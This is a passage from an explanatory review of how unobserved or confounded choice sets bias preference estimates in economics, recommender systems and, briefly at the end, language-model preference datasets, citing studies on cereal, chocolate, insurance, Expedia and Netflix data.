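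This is choice-set misspecification in a survey where the researchers wrote every option. The assumed set contains the new resort and staying at home, but the actual choice set also includes the existing resort. A forced choice between two hypothetical resorts would avoid the error if Luce independence held, because the existing resort would not affect the odds of choosing one over the other. But people who want neither would have to pick one, and their answers would not show whether anyone would make the trip.

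The paper proposes keeping the "no purchase" answer and including the real substitutes in the model. Researchers need to know which substitutes exist, but not which one each person likes best. In the paper's empirical illustration, comparing models with and without the substitutes suggests that ignoring them can noticeably bias the estimated benefits.

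## Market data in which the options people considered are unknown

Survey designers know which options they listed, but economists who study real purchases often know only what was on sale and what each person bought, not what each person considered. A shopper may have overlooked a product, a shop may have sold out of a brand, or a doctor may have told a patient about only two of the nearby hospitals. Economists have worked on this problem since the 1970s and found several ways around it, each of which replaces the missing information with an assumption.

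### One market share, many explanations

In 1977 the economist Charles Manski split a choice into two stages. A person first ends up with a set of options, by whatever route, and then picks from that set. The probability of choosing option j is therefore

$$P(j) = \sum_{C \ni j} P(C)\,P(j \mid C)$$

The sum is over every set C that contains j. P(C) is the probability that the person's choice set is C, and P(j | C) is usually the logit probability of choosing j from C.

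Suppose a town has two brands of coffee, A and B. Everyone considers A, 30% also consider B, and 80% of those who consider both choose B. The other 70% never buy B, so its market share is 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.8, or 24%. An analyst who assumes that everyone considered both brands will estimate B's value minus A's as ln(0.24/0.76), or −1.15, and conclude that people like B less than A. Among the people who considered both, the difference is ln(0.8/0.2), or +1.39, in B's favour.

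The market share fits many other explanations equally well:

| Share who consider B | Share of those who choose B | Value of B minus value of A |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 24% | −1.15 |
| 48% | 50% | 0 |
| 30% | 80% | +1.39 |
| 25% | 96% | +3.18 |

Even an analyst who knew that 30% of people considered B could not tell what the whole town would choose after seeing both brands, because the people who noticed B may have noticed it because it suits them. If the other 70% could have any tastes, the share of the town that would choose B could be anywhere from 24% to 94%. Most of the methods below avoid this difficulty by assuming that the options people consider do not depend on tastes the analyst cannot observe. This assumption describes recommender systems poorly.

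### What it costs to assume too many options

In *A survey of preference estimation with unobserved choice set heterogeneity*, Crawford, Griffith and Iaria (2020) used simulations to measure the distortion. They simulated 1,000 people who each made ten choices from up to five options. Everyone followed the logit rule and put a weight of 2 on one feature. They then fitted a logit model that assumed all five options were always available.

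| People with restricted sets | Options they had | Error in the estimated weight |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4 of 5 | 11% |
| 30% | 4 of 5 | 26% |
| 50% | 4 of 5 | 36% |
| 30% | 2 of 5 | 57% |

In every case, the model's estimate of how much people cared about the feature was too low. People had passed over options with more of the feature, and the model counted this as evidence that they cared less about it.

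Economists often use a more flexible model, the mixed logit, which lets the weight vary from person to person, but it did not solve the problem. With 10% of people missing one option, its estimate of the average weight was almost right. But the differences in options showed up as differences in taste, with an estimated standard deviation of about 0.5 even though everyone had the same weight.

The errors come from options the analyst wrongly adds. Under the logit rule, leaving options out need not cause bias, as McFadden's sampling result showed. As in the lava example, a wrongly added option causes more error the more the person would have liked it. This supports Jonnavittula and Losey's advice to assume few options, as long as people really had those options.

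### Averaging over the possible sets

The most popular remedy is to estimate both of Manski's stages together, an approach that Crawford and colleagues call integrating over the unobserved sets. The analyst writes a formula for the probability of each set, puts it into Manski's sum, and looks for the preferences and set probabilities that best explain the purchases.

Goeree (2008), in *Limited Information and Advertising in the U.S. Personal Computer Industry*, applied this to a market in which products changed quickly and the top firms spent more than $2 billion a year on advertising. In this model, advertising influences which computers a buyer knows about. If φ_k is the probability that a buyer considers computer k, the probability of a set C is

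$$P(C) = \prod_{k \in C} \varphi_k \prod_{k \notin C} (1 - \varphi_k)$$

A buyer who considers one computer with probability 0.5 and another with probability 0.2 considers both with probability 0.1.

The formula assumes that considering one computer makes a buyer no more or less likely to consider another. This is false for someone who looks at everything on display in a shop that sells a single brand. Crawford and colleagues add that the formula gives every combination of computers some chance of being the set a buyer considered, even combinations that no buyer could have considered, and that this can bias the estimates.

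The number of possible sets also makes estimation difficult in practice. Ten products can form 1,023 different sets, and each further product roughly doubles the number. Goeree's data had more than 2,100 products, so the estimation used a random sample of sets. Past purchases can also shorten the calculation, since a person must have considered whatever they bought. If a shopper has bought two of four products, only four of the 15 possible sets contain both.

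Goeree estimated that manufacturers charged 19% more than their production costs, and attributed much of this markup to buyers' limited information. The typical markup was about a quarter as large in estimates that assumed buyers knew about every computer. The difference arises because buyers who know of few alternatives are less likely to switch when a price rises, which lets firms charge more.

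Modelling both stages lets researchers predict what would happen if people knew about more products. But they have to separate attention from value in the data, and they usually do this by finding something that affects only one of them. Advertising is a common choice, on the assumption that it makes people aware of a product without making them like it more. Abaluck and Adams-Prassl (2021), in *What Do Consumers Consider Before They Choose?*, call such assumptions questionable. Advertising may well change how much people want a product. The assumption that prices don't affect attention is also doubtful, since people have more reason to look around when they could save more money.

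### Small sets built from past purchases

Sometimes analysts don't need to model the unknown sets because the sets don't affect the comparison being made. Suppose that some people never think about buying coffee, while everyone else considers every brand. The first group's inattention raises the number of people who buy nothing, but it doesn't change the ratio of brand A's sales to brand B's, so an analyst who compares the brands only with each other can ignore it.

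Crawford and colleagues extend this idea, which they call differencing out, to records of repeated purchases. They replace each person's unknown set with a "sufficient set", a smaller set that the person's own choices show to lie within it. The right construction depends on how the real set changes over time:

- If the set stays the same, it must contain everything the person bought at any point in the records.
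- If it only grows, as when a shopper keeps discovering brands, then on each occasion it contains everything bought up to that point.
- If several people share a set, such as children who live on the same street and attend the same school, it contains whatever any of them chose.

The analyst then fits a logit model as if the sufficient set were the whole set. In Crawford and colleagues' simulations, the error with this method was at most 1.3%, even where using the full set gave an error of 57%.

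However, Guevara (2022), in *A Note on "A survey of preference estimation with unobserved choice set heterogeneity"*, points out that the survey misstated McFadden's result by saying that any subset of the true choice set can be used to estimate preferences. McFadden's method generally needs a correction for how the analyst selected the subset. Here, the person's own choices determine the subset.

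Suppose everyone considers coffees A and B and buys A 80% of the time, so the true gap in log-odds is 1.39. An analyst has three purchases per person and assumes the brands each person bought are the only ones that person considered. About half of people buy A all three times, so the analyst assumes they considered only A, and their purchases drop out of the estimate. Among those who bought both brands, A accounts for just 60% of purchases, which implies a gap of 0.41. With ten purchases per person, the estimate rises to 1.24 because fewer people buy the same brand every time.

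Guevara derives the correction and sets out when an analyst can ignore it. One such case is when the analyst compares a person's sequence of purchases only with reorderings of that sequence. If someone bought A, A and B, the analyst would have built the same set of sequences whatever order they bought them in. The analyst can learn from the order whether the person bought B when it was cheap, and so how much price matters to them, but not how much they like B in general, because every reordering contains the same number of purchases of B.

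### Chocolate bars in the UK

Crawford and colleagues applied sufficient sets to data from 532 women in the UK who recorded the snacks they bought while out between 2009 and 2014. The data cover 130,304 purchases. More than 100 chocolate products were on sale at any time. The researchers used sets of different sizes to estimate how strongly the women responded to price and advertising.

| Assumed set | Average price coefficient | Average advertising coefficient |
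|---|---|---|
| Everything available in that type of shop | −1.78 | 0.168 |
| Everything the woman had bought so far | −0.92 | 0.054 |
| Everything she had bought in the past 12 months | −0.64 | 0.033 |

Under the largest sets, a one-standard-deviation increase in advertising exposure raised the value of a bar by 52p (the average bar cost 58p). When the sets contained only bars bought in the past 12 months, it was 28p. Crawford and colleagues suggest that the larger figure reflects advertising both bringing a bar to someone's attention and making them want it more. A woman already knows about the bars she has bought, so the smaller figure should mainly reflect the second effect.

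Wrongly added options made the women seem more sensitive to price, whereas in the simulations they made people seem less sensitive to a feature. This may be because the simulations removed options at random, while shoppers might be especially likely to ignore expensive bars. Treating those bars as considered would then make inattention look like a dislike of high prices. An analyst therefore can't assume that a mistake about the option set will always make preferences look weaker.

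The smaller sets may be wrong too. If the women had considered everything in both a larger and a smaller set, the two sets should give similar estimates. For 83% of women, the price coefficients from the full range and from their purchase history differed at the 1% significance level. Even shortening the history from 12 months to 11 produced such a difference for 42% of them. The 12-month sets may still have contained bars the women no longer considered, or the logit rule may have been wrong. Crawford and colleagues acknowledge that the test cannot fully separate these explanations. The lack of Guevara's correction might also contribute to the differences.

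### Repeated purchases of breakfast cereal

Repeated purchases can also distinguish a product that few people consider from one that many people consider and few like. In the example of the two coffees, where B has a 24% share, we can compare two of the explanations over three purchases.

| | Everyone considers both, and picks B 24% of the time | 30% consider both, and pick B 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
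| Buy B all three times | 1.4% | 15.4% |
| Never buy B | 43.9% | 70.2% |

If many households buy a product occasionally, it is widely considered, but households usually choose something else. If only a few households buy it, but do so nearly every time, then few households consider it and those that do usually prefer it.

Aguiar and Kashaev (2019), in *Identification and Estimation of Discrete Choice Models with Unobserved Choice Sets*, prove that purchase data can identify both the sets of options people considered and how they choose from each set. The method needs at least three purchases from each household while its set stays the same. With only three or four purchases, it also requires that the market contain no more distinct sets than products. Enough purchases remove this restriction, and for five products eleven are always enough. Unlike most other methods, it allows households with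 different sets to have different tastes.

The method's main weakness is that it attributes lasting differences between similar households to the sets of products they considered. The basic version assumes that two households with the same set and the same observed characteristics have the same probability of buying each product. The right-hand column of the table could also describe a town in which everyone considers both coffees, but 30% of people like B and 70% strongly dislike it. The method would classify the 70% as not having considered B.

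Aguiar and Kashaev applied the method to 47,509 American households that bought cereal on three consecutive shopping trips. They grouped the cereals into five brands: General Mills, Kellogg, Quaker, store brands and all others. About 70% of households considered four or five of these, and about 16% considered only one. Only 58% considered Quaker, compared with around 80% for each of the others. Given the method's weakness, some of the households classed as not considering Quaker had probably tried it and disliked it.

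Allowing households to consider different sets of brands changed the estimated response to prices. In the largest market, assuming that everyone considered all five brands implied that a 1% rise in Quaker's price would reduce its sales by 2.4%. With estimated sets, the fall was 0.7%. For General Mills, the fall was 2.3% under the first approach and 1.4% under the second. When everyone was assumed to consider all five brands, General Mills was the favourite in four of the five largest markets. Among households estimated to have considered all five, it was the favourite in only one.

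The exact figures are open to doubt. The estimated price coefficient was −5.8 for households that considered every brand, but about ten times as large in magnitude, −56.5, for those that considered every brand except Quaker. The method also needs a lot of data. In simulations with 2,000 households and five true sets, it recovered all five sets 64% of the time in one design and 29% of the time in another, although it found at least four on average. The cereal study had an average of about 1,400 households in each of its 34 markets. The study is good evidence that assuming full consideration can distort demand estimates, but weaker evidence about which brands any particular group considered.

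Sometimes the records show which products were missing. Conlon and Mortimer used sales data with stock-outs in a 2013 study of demand when products are not always available. Aguiar and Kashaev note that those data covered 44 products with at most three stock-outs at a time, which leaves no more than eight possible sets. Such stock records remove much of the uncertainty about what people could buy, but they do not show which in-stock products a buyer noticed.

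### Asymmetric responses to price

Abaluck and Adams-Prassl separate attention from value without needing a variable that affects only one of them. They start from a symmetry in standard models. Suppose people have an insurance plan that renews unless they switch. If they compare all the plans every year, raising their current plan's price by $100 should have the same effect on switching as cutting every rival plan's price by $100, since both change the price gap by the same amount.

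Inattentive people break this symmetry. Someone who looks at other plans only after an unpleasant bill will respond to a rise in their own plan's price but miss a cut in rivals' prices. Suppose 10% of people normally switch. A $100 cut in rivals' prices raises this to 12%, while a $100 rise in the current plan's price raises it to 16%. Among people who are paying attention, both changes should increase switching by the same factor, which is 1.2 based on the cut in rivals' prices. The further increase from 12% to 16% must come from more people paying attention, so the share who do so rose by a third.

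This calculation gives the proportional change in attention, not its level. Attention could have risen from 15% to 20% or from 60% to 80%. To find the level in this simple case, the analyst needs a further assumption, such as that everyone would start looking if the price were high enough. The calculation also assumes that rivals' prices do not affect attention. Abaluck and Adams-Prassl also study a second class of models, in which people consider each product independently, with a probability that depends on that product's own characteristics. In these models, the analyst can infer the probabilities from asymmetries between products.

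They tested the method in a laboratory, where participants chose from known subsets of ten goods. From the choices alone, the method accurately recovered how often each good had been available and the preferences the researchers estimated using the true sets. This is unusually direct evidence that such a method can work. However, the experimenters controlled which goods were available, so the experiment does not show that attention in a real market follows the model.

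Whether people considered the other options can affect whether a policy works. In Medicare Part D, the American prescription drug insurance programme for older people, more than 90% of members keep the same plan each year. Some economists have proposed moving people automatically into cheaper plans and letting them opt out. If members had considered every plan and stayed because switching is a nuisance, they would opt out and the policy would achieve nothing. Abaluck and Adams-Prassl instead find a high degree of inattention. They estimate that moving everyone would bring negligible benefits on average, because adjusting to a new plan is burdensome, but that moving only those who would save at least $300 would bring large benefits.

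### Bounds instead of a single answer

Barseghyan, Coughlin and colleagues (2021), in *Heterogeneous Choice Sets and Preferences*, make the much weaker assumption that everyone considers at least some minimum number of options. If there are five options and everyone considers at least three, each person must choose one of their three favourites, since at worst the top two are missing. So if 30% of people choose an option, it must be among the top three for at least 30% of them. The method rules out any description of people's preferences that violates such a condition. This leaves a range instead of a single estimate, but it allows the options people consider to depend on their tastes in any way.

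The researchers applied this to 111,890 households buying car insurance from a large American company. Each household chose a deductible, the part of the repair bill it pays itself after an accident. A lower deductible means a higher premium.

| Deductible | $100 | $200 | $250 | $500 | $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of households | 1.1% | 15.2% | 13.7% | 65.4% | 4.6% |

More households chose the $200 deductible than chose $100 and $250 combined, which is hard to explain. The company charged the same amount to lower the deductible from $250 to $200 as to lower it from $200 to $100. The second step gives twice the reduction for the same money, so a household that finds the first step worthwhile should also take the second, and one that doesn't should stay at $250. At any reasonable level of risk aversion, $200 was the best choice for almost nobody.

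Standard logit models, even those that allow for random errors and varied tastes, cannot produce this pattern if everyone considers all five deductibles. The pattern can arise if households consider only some of them. Sales agents may not have quoted every deductible, or households may have dismissed some without comparing them. Barseghyan and colleagues estimate that restricted sets are needed to explain the choices of at least 76% of households, including at least 11% who must have been missing two of the five options.

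These figures depend on the researchers' model of how people value insurance, and on the assumption that how many deductibles a household considers is unrelated to its attitude to risk. Only 16.7% of households chose a deductible that was not the best choice at any level of risk aversion the model allows. The rest of the 76% comes from comparing the model's predictions with the choices of whole groups. For example, if the $1,000 deductible should be best for 20% of a group but only 5% choose it, at most a quarter of the group can have considered all five deductibles, because everyone who did so and found it best would have chosen it. If the model is wrong about how many should find it best, the estimate is wrong too. Some households may also have considered all five deductibles and picked $200 because it sounded like a sensible amount.

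The study also shows that much of an apparently precise answer can come from assumptions about attention. Barseghyan and colleagues measure risk aversion by how much more than the expected loss of $100 a household would pay to avoid a 10% chance of losing $1,000. They estimated this amount for a household with average risk aversion.

| Assumption about the sets | Amount the household would pay |
|---|---|
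| At least three deductibles, chosen in any way | $62 to $307 |
| At least three, with all sets of the same size equally likely | $115 to $117 |
| At least three, with each deductible entering independently | $211 to $216 |

The last two rows use the same households and the same theory of risk. Each gives a very narrow range, but the ranges are almost $100 apart. The data rejected the assumption in the second row. The assumption in the third row resembles Goeree's model of computer buyers. The range it gives falls inside the wide range in the first row, but so do many other possibilities.

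The wide range is still useful. Earlier research on car insurance had found levels of risk aversion that many economists considered implausibly high, including one estimate equivalent to $267. The bounds show that much lower levels could explain the choices if some households had restricted option sets. But bounds can become too wide to be informative. When the researchers allowed for random variation in value half as large as the typical price difference between neighbouring deductibles, they could no longer rule out that every household was indifferent to risk.

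### Products that nobody has offered

All these methods start with a list of existing products and estimate which of them each person considered. In Manski's formula, a product that is in nobody's set has zero probability of being chosen, whatever its value. The purchases are equally probable whether people would love the product or hate it, so no method of fitting the formula can reveal which is true. Aguiar and Kashaev's method likewise recovers how people choose only for sets that occur in the market. They point out that a product nobody ever buys may be missing from every set or always worse than something else.

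Records of when people didn't buy a product do not show whether they wanted a version that was unavailable. The women in the chocolate study bought no chocolate on about 40% of the occasions when they bought a snack. Some of them may have wanted a kind of bar that no shop stocked, but the data do not distinguish them from women who wanted crisps.

An analyst can predict demand for some new products by describing products in terms of their features. Crawford and colleagues mention commuters in the San Francisco Bay Area, who chose between car and bus before the BART rail system opened. Those choices could show how much commuters cared about cost and travel time, which would help predict how many would take a train with a given fare and timetable. But if the train also had tables to work at, which neither cars nor buses offered, past choices could not show how much commuters would value them,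 just as comparisons of equally warm answers could not show how much annotators valued warmth. Finding out which commuters had considered the bus would improve the estimates for cost and time, but the value of tables would still be unknown.

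## Data in which the options were selected for the person choosing

A streaming service knows which films were on a viewer's home page, whereas an economist studying shoppers often has to guess at their options. But the service chose those films to suit the viewer, which can cause choice-set confounding. Tomlinson, Ugander and Benson (2021), in *Choice Set Confounding in Discrete Choice*, show that this bias can arise only when people have different tastes and the options they see depend on those tastes. When both conditions hold, the choices people make from a list may show only how the kind of person who gets that list would choose from it, rather than how the whole population would.

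### Cats, dogs and fish

Tomlinson and colleagues illustrate the problem with an example in which people choose a pet. A quarter of them are cat people, who pick a dog 25% of the time. The rest are dog people, who pick a dog 75% of the time. Nobody picks a fish. Three quarters of cat people choose between a cat and a dog, and the other quarter are also offered a fish. For dog people, these proportions are reversed. With 1,600 people, the results are as follows.

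| List | Cat people | Dog people | People who choose a dog | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cats and dogs | 300 | 300 | 75 + 225 = 300 | 50% |
| Cats, dogs and fish | 100 | 900 | 25 + 675 = 700 | 70% |
| Both lists together | 400 | 1,200 | 1,000 | 62.5% |

Having fish on the list doesn't change anyone's choice. If everyone saw the same list, 62.5% would choose a dog, with or without fish on it. Dogs are chosen more often from the list with fish because nine in ten of the people who see it are dog people. An analyst who has only the lists and the choices will wrongly conclude that fish make dogs more appealing.

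People with stable tastes produce this result because their lists depend on those tastes, though it looks like an attraction effect with fish as the decoy.

Tomlinson and colleagues prove that confounded data can show any pattern of choices, even if every person follows the logit rule with fixed values. Their proof assigns each possible list its own type of person, who sees only that list and whose values produce the required choice probabilities. Three pets make seven possible lists, so seven types of people are enough. No real recommender sorts people this neatly, but the theorem means that an analyst can never distinguish confounding from a real context effect using lists and choices alone, and also needs information about the people or how they came to see their lists.

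### Commuters in San Francisco

Researchers have often tested models of context effects on two surveys of how San Francisco residents travel to work and to the shops. In the work survey, 1,661 people could drive alone, share a car or take public transport, and 72% of them drove alone. Another 829 people had the same options and could also cycle, and 83% of them drove alone. A reader who took these figures at face value would conclude that having a bicycle available makes driving alone more attractive.

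Tomlinson and colleagues measured how much a logit model's fit improved when each option's value could depend on the other options present, both with and without the respondents' personal characteristics in the model. The table gives the gain in log-likelihood, a standard measure of fit, and the probability (p) of a gain at least that large if there were no context effects.

| Survey | Gain without personal characteristics | Gain with personal characteristics |
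|---|---|---|
| Travel to work | 85 (p < 0.0000000001) | 20 (p = 0.08) |
| Travel to shops | 96 (p < 0.0000000001) | 29 (p = 0.36) |

Once the model included personal characteristics, the apparent context effects were no longer statistically significant. Adding these characteristics to the plain logit model improved the fit by 883 for work and 343 for shopping, far more than the context effects did.

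The survey's compilers inferred each person's list of travel options from that person's answers. Walking counted as an option if the destination was less than four miles away, and driving if the person had a licence and the household had a car. The lists therefore reflected where people lived and what they owned, both of which also affect how they prefer to travel.

A p-value of 0.08 doesn't rule out a modest context effect for trips to work. The inferred lists may also be wrong for some people, such as a licensed driver whose partner has taken the car. Still, most of what looked like a context effect in these surveys was probably confounding.

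Researchers still use the same data as evidence for context effects. In *DeepHalo*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) present a neural network that models how several options jointly affect the value of another. On the San Francisco surveys, which they analysed without personal characteristics, it predicted unseen choices better than a plain logit model and slightly better than a model with only pairwise context effects. They take this as a sign that modelling complex context effects is valuable. But the unseen choices come from the same surveys and have the same confounding, so one would also expect better predictions from a model that uses the list of options as information about the person choosing. Such a model can be useful as long as people keep getting their options in the same way, but it may fail when a planner gives everyone a new option.

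### Weighting the choices

Tomlinson and colleagues adapt two remedies from medical statistics, where doctors' decisions about whom to treat cause a similar problem. One is inverse probability weighting.

1. Use people's recorded characteristics, x, to estimate the probability P(C | x) that a person like this would see the list C that they actually saw.
2. Give each choice a weight of 1 divided by that probability, so that choices from unlikely lists count for more.
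3. Fit the choice model to the weighted data, by finding the values that maximise

$$\sum \frac{1}{P(C \mid x)} \, \log P(i \mid C)$$

where i is the option the person chose and the sum runs over all the observed choices.

In the pet example, a cat person had a 3/4 chance of seeing the list without fish, so each of the 300 cat people who saw it counts as 4/3 of a person. A dog person had a 1/4 chance, so each of the 300 dog people who saw it counts as four. The weighted group has 400 cat people and 1,200 dog people, the same mix as the population, and 62.5% of the group chooses a dog. The same calculation for the list with fish also gives 62.5%.

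This works only if the recorded characteristics account for any link between people's tastes and the lists they saw. That is plausible if a recommender made the lists and the analyst has all the information the recommender used. It is much less plausible if people built their own lists by clicking around an online shop, since an analyst who knows only their age and gender won't know why they clicked.

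Everyone must also have had some chance of seeing each list. If dog people never saw the list without fish, the data would contain only cat people's choices from it. Weighting only multiplies the choices people made, so the estimated share choosing a dog from that list would be 25%. Very small chances also cause problems, because a person who saw a list they had a one in 1,000 chance of seeing counts as 1,000 people, and one unusual choice can distort the estimate.

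Filling such gaps requires another assumption, which may not fill them completely. *Semiparametric inference on identification sets in choice modeling* (2026) considers lists that are absent from the data, assuming that different types of people each follow the logit rule. Even with this assumption, the data may determine only a range for the probability of each choice.

### Adding personal characteristics to the model

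The other remedy, regression, leaves the data unweighted and lets the value of each option depend on who is choosing. In its simplest form, the value of option i to a person with characteristics x is

$$v_i(x) = u_i + \gamma_i \cdot x$$

where u_i is a baseline value and γ_i describes how the value changes with each characteristic. If x records whether someone is a cat person or a dog person, the model will find that cat people choose a dog 25% of the time and dog people 75% of the time, whichever list they see. Averaging over the population gives 62.5%. The San Francisco analysis used this method.

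Regression requires the characteristics to capture all the differences in taste that matter, and the formula for value to be right. This is usually harder to satisfy than the condition for weighting, because it is easier to know everything a recommender used than everything people care about. However, regression predicts what each individual will choose, while weighting recovers only the average. Regression also gives estimates for options that a group never saw, but these are extrapolations from the formula. Combining the two methods gives some protection if one set of assumptions fails, but makes the estimates noisier.

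Tomlinson and colleagues tested both remedies on 10,000 simulated choices among 20 items. As they tailored the lists more closely to people's tastes, an ordinary logit model became better at predicting choices from other tailored lists and worse at predicting choices from random ones. A developer who checked the model only on tailored lists would have thought it was improving. Weighting improved the model's predictions for random lists. Regression also predicted those choices well, without weighting, when the model had the right form and characteristics. The simulation favored weighting because a quarter of the lists were random, which gave everyone some chance of seeing any list.

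### Hotel bookings on Expedia

The travel site Expedia has released data in which each list is a page of search results and each choice is a booking. Tomlinson and colleagues described the hotels by their star rating, review score, location score, price and whether they were on promotion. Unlike in the San Francisco data, adding personal characteristics hardly reduced the apparent context effects. Modelling these effects improved the fit by 2,345 without the characteristics and by 2,294 with them. The effects may be real, but characteristics such as the number of children in the party and the length of the stay are unlikely to capture people's taste in hotels.

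Those details are more useful for predicting which hotels Expedia would list, so the team turned to weighting. There were far too many possible lists to estimate a probability for each one, so they modelled the average features of a list, such as its average price, as varying around a value they predicted from the search details.

Weighting sharply reduced the estimated aversion to high prices in all four fitted models. Suppose a family wants a four-star hotel near the beach, and every hotel on the page fits that description. The family will probably book the cheapest, so price will seem to matter more than anything else. A random list would include many cheap hotels that didn't suit them in other ways, so location and stars would affect their choice more. Weighting also weakened the context effects involving price but didn't eliminate them.

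Weighting the bookings raised the log-likelihood of the simplest model by about 53,000, compared with about 3,500 from switching to the most complex model without weights. Tomlinson and colleagues conclude that accounting for confounding makes the bookings look much more like the choices of people who pick what they value most. Part of the improvement in fit may arise because random lists would include more hotels that hardly anyone wants, which makes choices easier to predict.

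Nobody observed what these customers would have booked from random lists, so the estimate of lower price aversion remains untested. If Expedia also used information missing from the dataset, such as a customer's past bookings, the weights would be wrong.

When the data has no information about the people choosing, their lists of options can be used instead. Someone whose list contains only romances probably likes romances. Tomlinson and colleagues tried this with data from an online shop, grouping shoppers by the kinds of products they had looked at and fitting a separate logit model to each group. These models explained purchases better than a mixed logit model, which had to infer the groups from the purchases alone. However, this method can only make predictions for shoppers already in the data.

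### Recording the options people passed over

Many recommenders learn only from what people clicked or bought. An item can then seem popular because the system displayed it often, a distortion known as exposure bias. Krause, Deriyeva and colleagues (2024), in *The Relevance of Item-Co-Exposure For Exposure Bias Mitigation*, measured how much also recording the rejected options reduces this bias.

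Krause and colleagues had each participant make 40 choices from lists of four educational courses. They picked five courses from a group of 50 and showed them 3.2 times as often as they otherwise would have. Most standard methods, which don't distinguish between courses a person rejected and courses they never saw, then ranked the five courses up to 17 places too high. Placing the five beside unpopular courses instead of popular ones also changed their ranks by 8 to 10 places. Choice models that took each whole list into account removed nearly all of both biases. The researchers caution that they set the amount of extra exposure arbitrarily, so the effects on a real site could be smaller or much larger.

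They also chose the lists without regard to each participant's tastes. In the pet example, the analyst had a full record of every list and still went wrong. So when a recommender tailors its lists, a record of the rejected options is necessary but may not be enough. Having many choices from each person helps, because a model can then estimate individual tastes directly.

The correction also depends on the choice rule. Krause and Oosterhuis (2025), in *A Non-Parametric Choice Model That Learns How Users Choose Between Recommended Options*, compare the logit rule with an alternative called the exponomial. In their example, both rules predict that people choose the better of two items 88.1% of the time, and that a third item, if added, will take 24.5% of choices. But the weakest item then gets 9.0% under the logit rule and 5.3% under the exponomial. A learner with the wrong rule will therefore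 misjudge items that often appear alongside better ones. Krause and Oosterhuis propose learning the rule from the data along with the preferences, and in tests on synthetic data this resisted exposure bias better than assuming a rule. Their method still treats the unobserved part of each item's value as independent, so it could not handle near-duplicates such as the red bus and the blue bus.

### Separating taste from recommendation at Netflix

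Netflix can check its estimates against experiments. In *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2025) fitted a choice model to 35 days of viewing by about two million American users, who could choose from around 7,000 titles. The model uses the same information about users and titles as the recommender. The researchers assume that the remaining variation in what people saw is effectively random, partly because the recommender deliberately tries out different recommendations. Few outsiders could make that assumption with much confidence.

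They then ran a five-week experiment with eight groups of about a million users each, making some kinds of titles more prominent and others less so. The model's predictions of which titles people would switch to had a correlation of 0.86 with the switches they actually made. This is much stronger support than the Expedia analysis has.

Users are far more likely to watch a title that Netflix recommends to them than an average user would be without the recommendation. Zielnicki and colleagues divide this gap into three parts:

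- 51.3% is there because Netflix recommends titles to people who were already more likely to watch them.
- 6.8% is the effect that the recommendation would have on an average user.
- 41.9% is the additional effect on the users Netflix picked, who respond more strongly than average.

An analyst who credited the whole gap to the recommendations would overestimate their effect on those users by a factor of about two.

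### How recommendations shape later data

A recommender that learns from its own records can preserve its mistakes. If it wrongly predicts that a viewer dislikes documentaries, it stops showing them and so gets no evidence to the contrary. It is hard to measure how often this happens because the records lack the evidence that would reveal the error.

Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied what happened when one of China's largest short-video platforms showed people videos it would normally have left out. For about a week in 2022, the platform carried videos of celebrities urging viewers to go to bed. For a randomly assigned 10% of users, the recommender gave these videos a small boost between 1 and 5 a.m. until the user had received one. In a sample of 200,000 users, 18% of the boosted group received one of the videos, compared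 with 2% of the others.

The campaign backfired. While it ran, late-night use was 14.75% higher in the boosted group, and total use was 2.18% higher. Eight weeks later, late-night use was still 3.6% higher. Over those eight weeks, gaming videos also had a 3.9% larger share of the feed than in the control group, and videos about books had a 2.4% smaller share. Luo and colleagues argue that the recommender had been showing some users too little celebrity content to reveal whether they liked it. They think the reminders produced the missing data and the recommender adjusted to it.

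Random assignment makes it very likely that the campaign caused the rise in use, but the reason for the rise is less certain. The share of celebrity entertainment rose by only 0.6% in the following weeks, much less than the share of gaming. The theory predicts the largest changes for users who had previously seen a moderate amount of celebrity content. The estimates fit this prediction, but the differences between groups were not statistically significant. People who stay up later may also watch different things at that hour, which would change the mix of content even if the recommender had learned nothing new about them.

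Simulations can follow the feedback for longer. In *The Diversity Paradox revisited*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026) based a simulation on real Amazon purchases and listening histories from the music site Last.fm. Simulated users sometimes followed a recommendation and sometimes chose for themselves, and the recommender periodically retrained on the results. At the end, users who relied more on recommendations could have more varied consumption than those who relied on them less. But at any fixed level of reliance, each user's consumption became less varied over time with every recommender tested, which a single comparison at the end would not have shown. Some of this narrowing may come from the simulation's design, because users who chose for themselves drew 80% of their candidates from items that were already popular with everyone or with them.

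An experiment with 8.6 million Netflix subscribers gives a more favourable picture. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) compared subscribers who kept an old version of the recommender for 60 days with others who received every update. The updates moved viewing from the most popular titles towards moderately popular ones. Aridor and colleagues suggest that a recommender recommends hits when it has little data about a title's audience, and that a better algorithm needs less data to find that audience. Viewing of the most niche titles hardly changed, perhaps because they still generated too little data. The experiment compares two recommenders over two months, so it doesn't show whether either one narrows a person's viewing over several years.

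Earlier recommendations can also bias the test of a replacement, because a new recommender tested on a small group of users learns mostly from data that the old one produced. Zheng and Zhao (2025), in *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments*, report that changes to ranking algorithms had small benefits in trials and consistently larger ones after launch. They give no figures, and other factors could explain the difference.

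### Showing some options at random

A company that controls the lists can prevent much of this bias by choosing part of each list at random. *MELODI* (2026), which describes a ranking model trained on purchases of displayed items, names random exposure for some users as one way to estimate the probabilities needed for weighting. The photo-selection system in *OptiCover* (2026) picks a photo at random 10% of the time. If 20 photos are eligible, each has at least a 0.5% chance of appearing, so no choice needs a weight above 200. The recommender in *ACT* (2025) places two random candidates in prominent positions for a small fraction of requests. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) works out which display probabilities would make later weighted estimates most accurate.

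Companies use random recommendations sparingly because they reduce engagement. Zielnicki and colleagues estimate that entirely random recommendations would make Netflix users 16% less likely to watch anything on a given day. The random options also usually come from a pool that the system has already filtered. If an earlier stage removed every documentary from a viewer's pool, a random draw from the rest would never include one.

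## Preference datasets for language models

Preference datasets for chatbots also draw on a filtered pool, because annotators usually choose among answers that language models wrote. If no model writes the kind of answer an annotator wants, the choices will not show that preference, however many annotators take part.

### How developers generate candidate responses

Developers usually collect answers by independent sampling, which means running a language model several times on the same prompt. They typically collect two to four answers and ask an annotator which is best. The answers differ because the model writes one word fragment at a time and draws each fragment at random according to its probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draws favour likely fragments. At a temperature of 1 the model uses its probabilities unchanged, and at 0 it always takes the most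 likely fragment.

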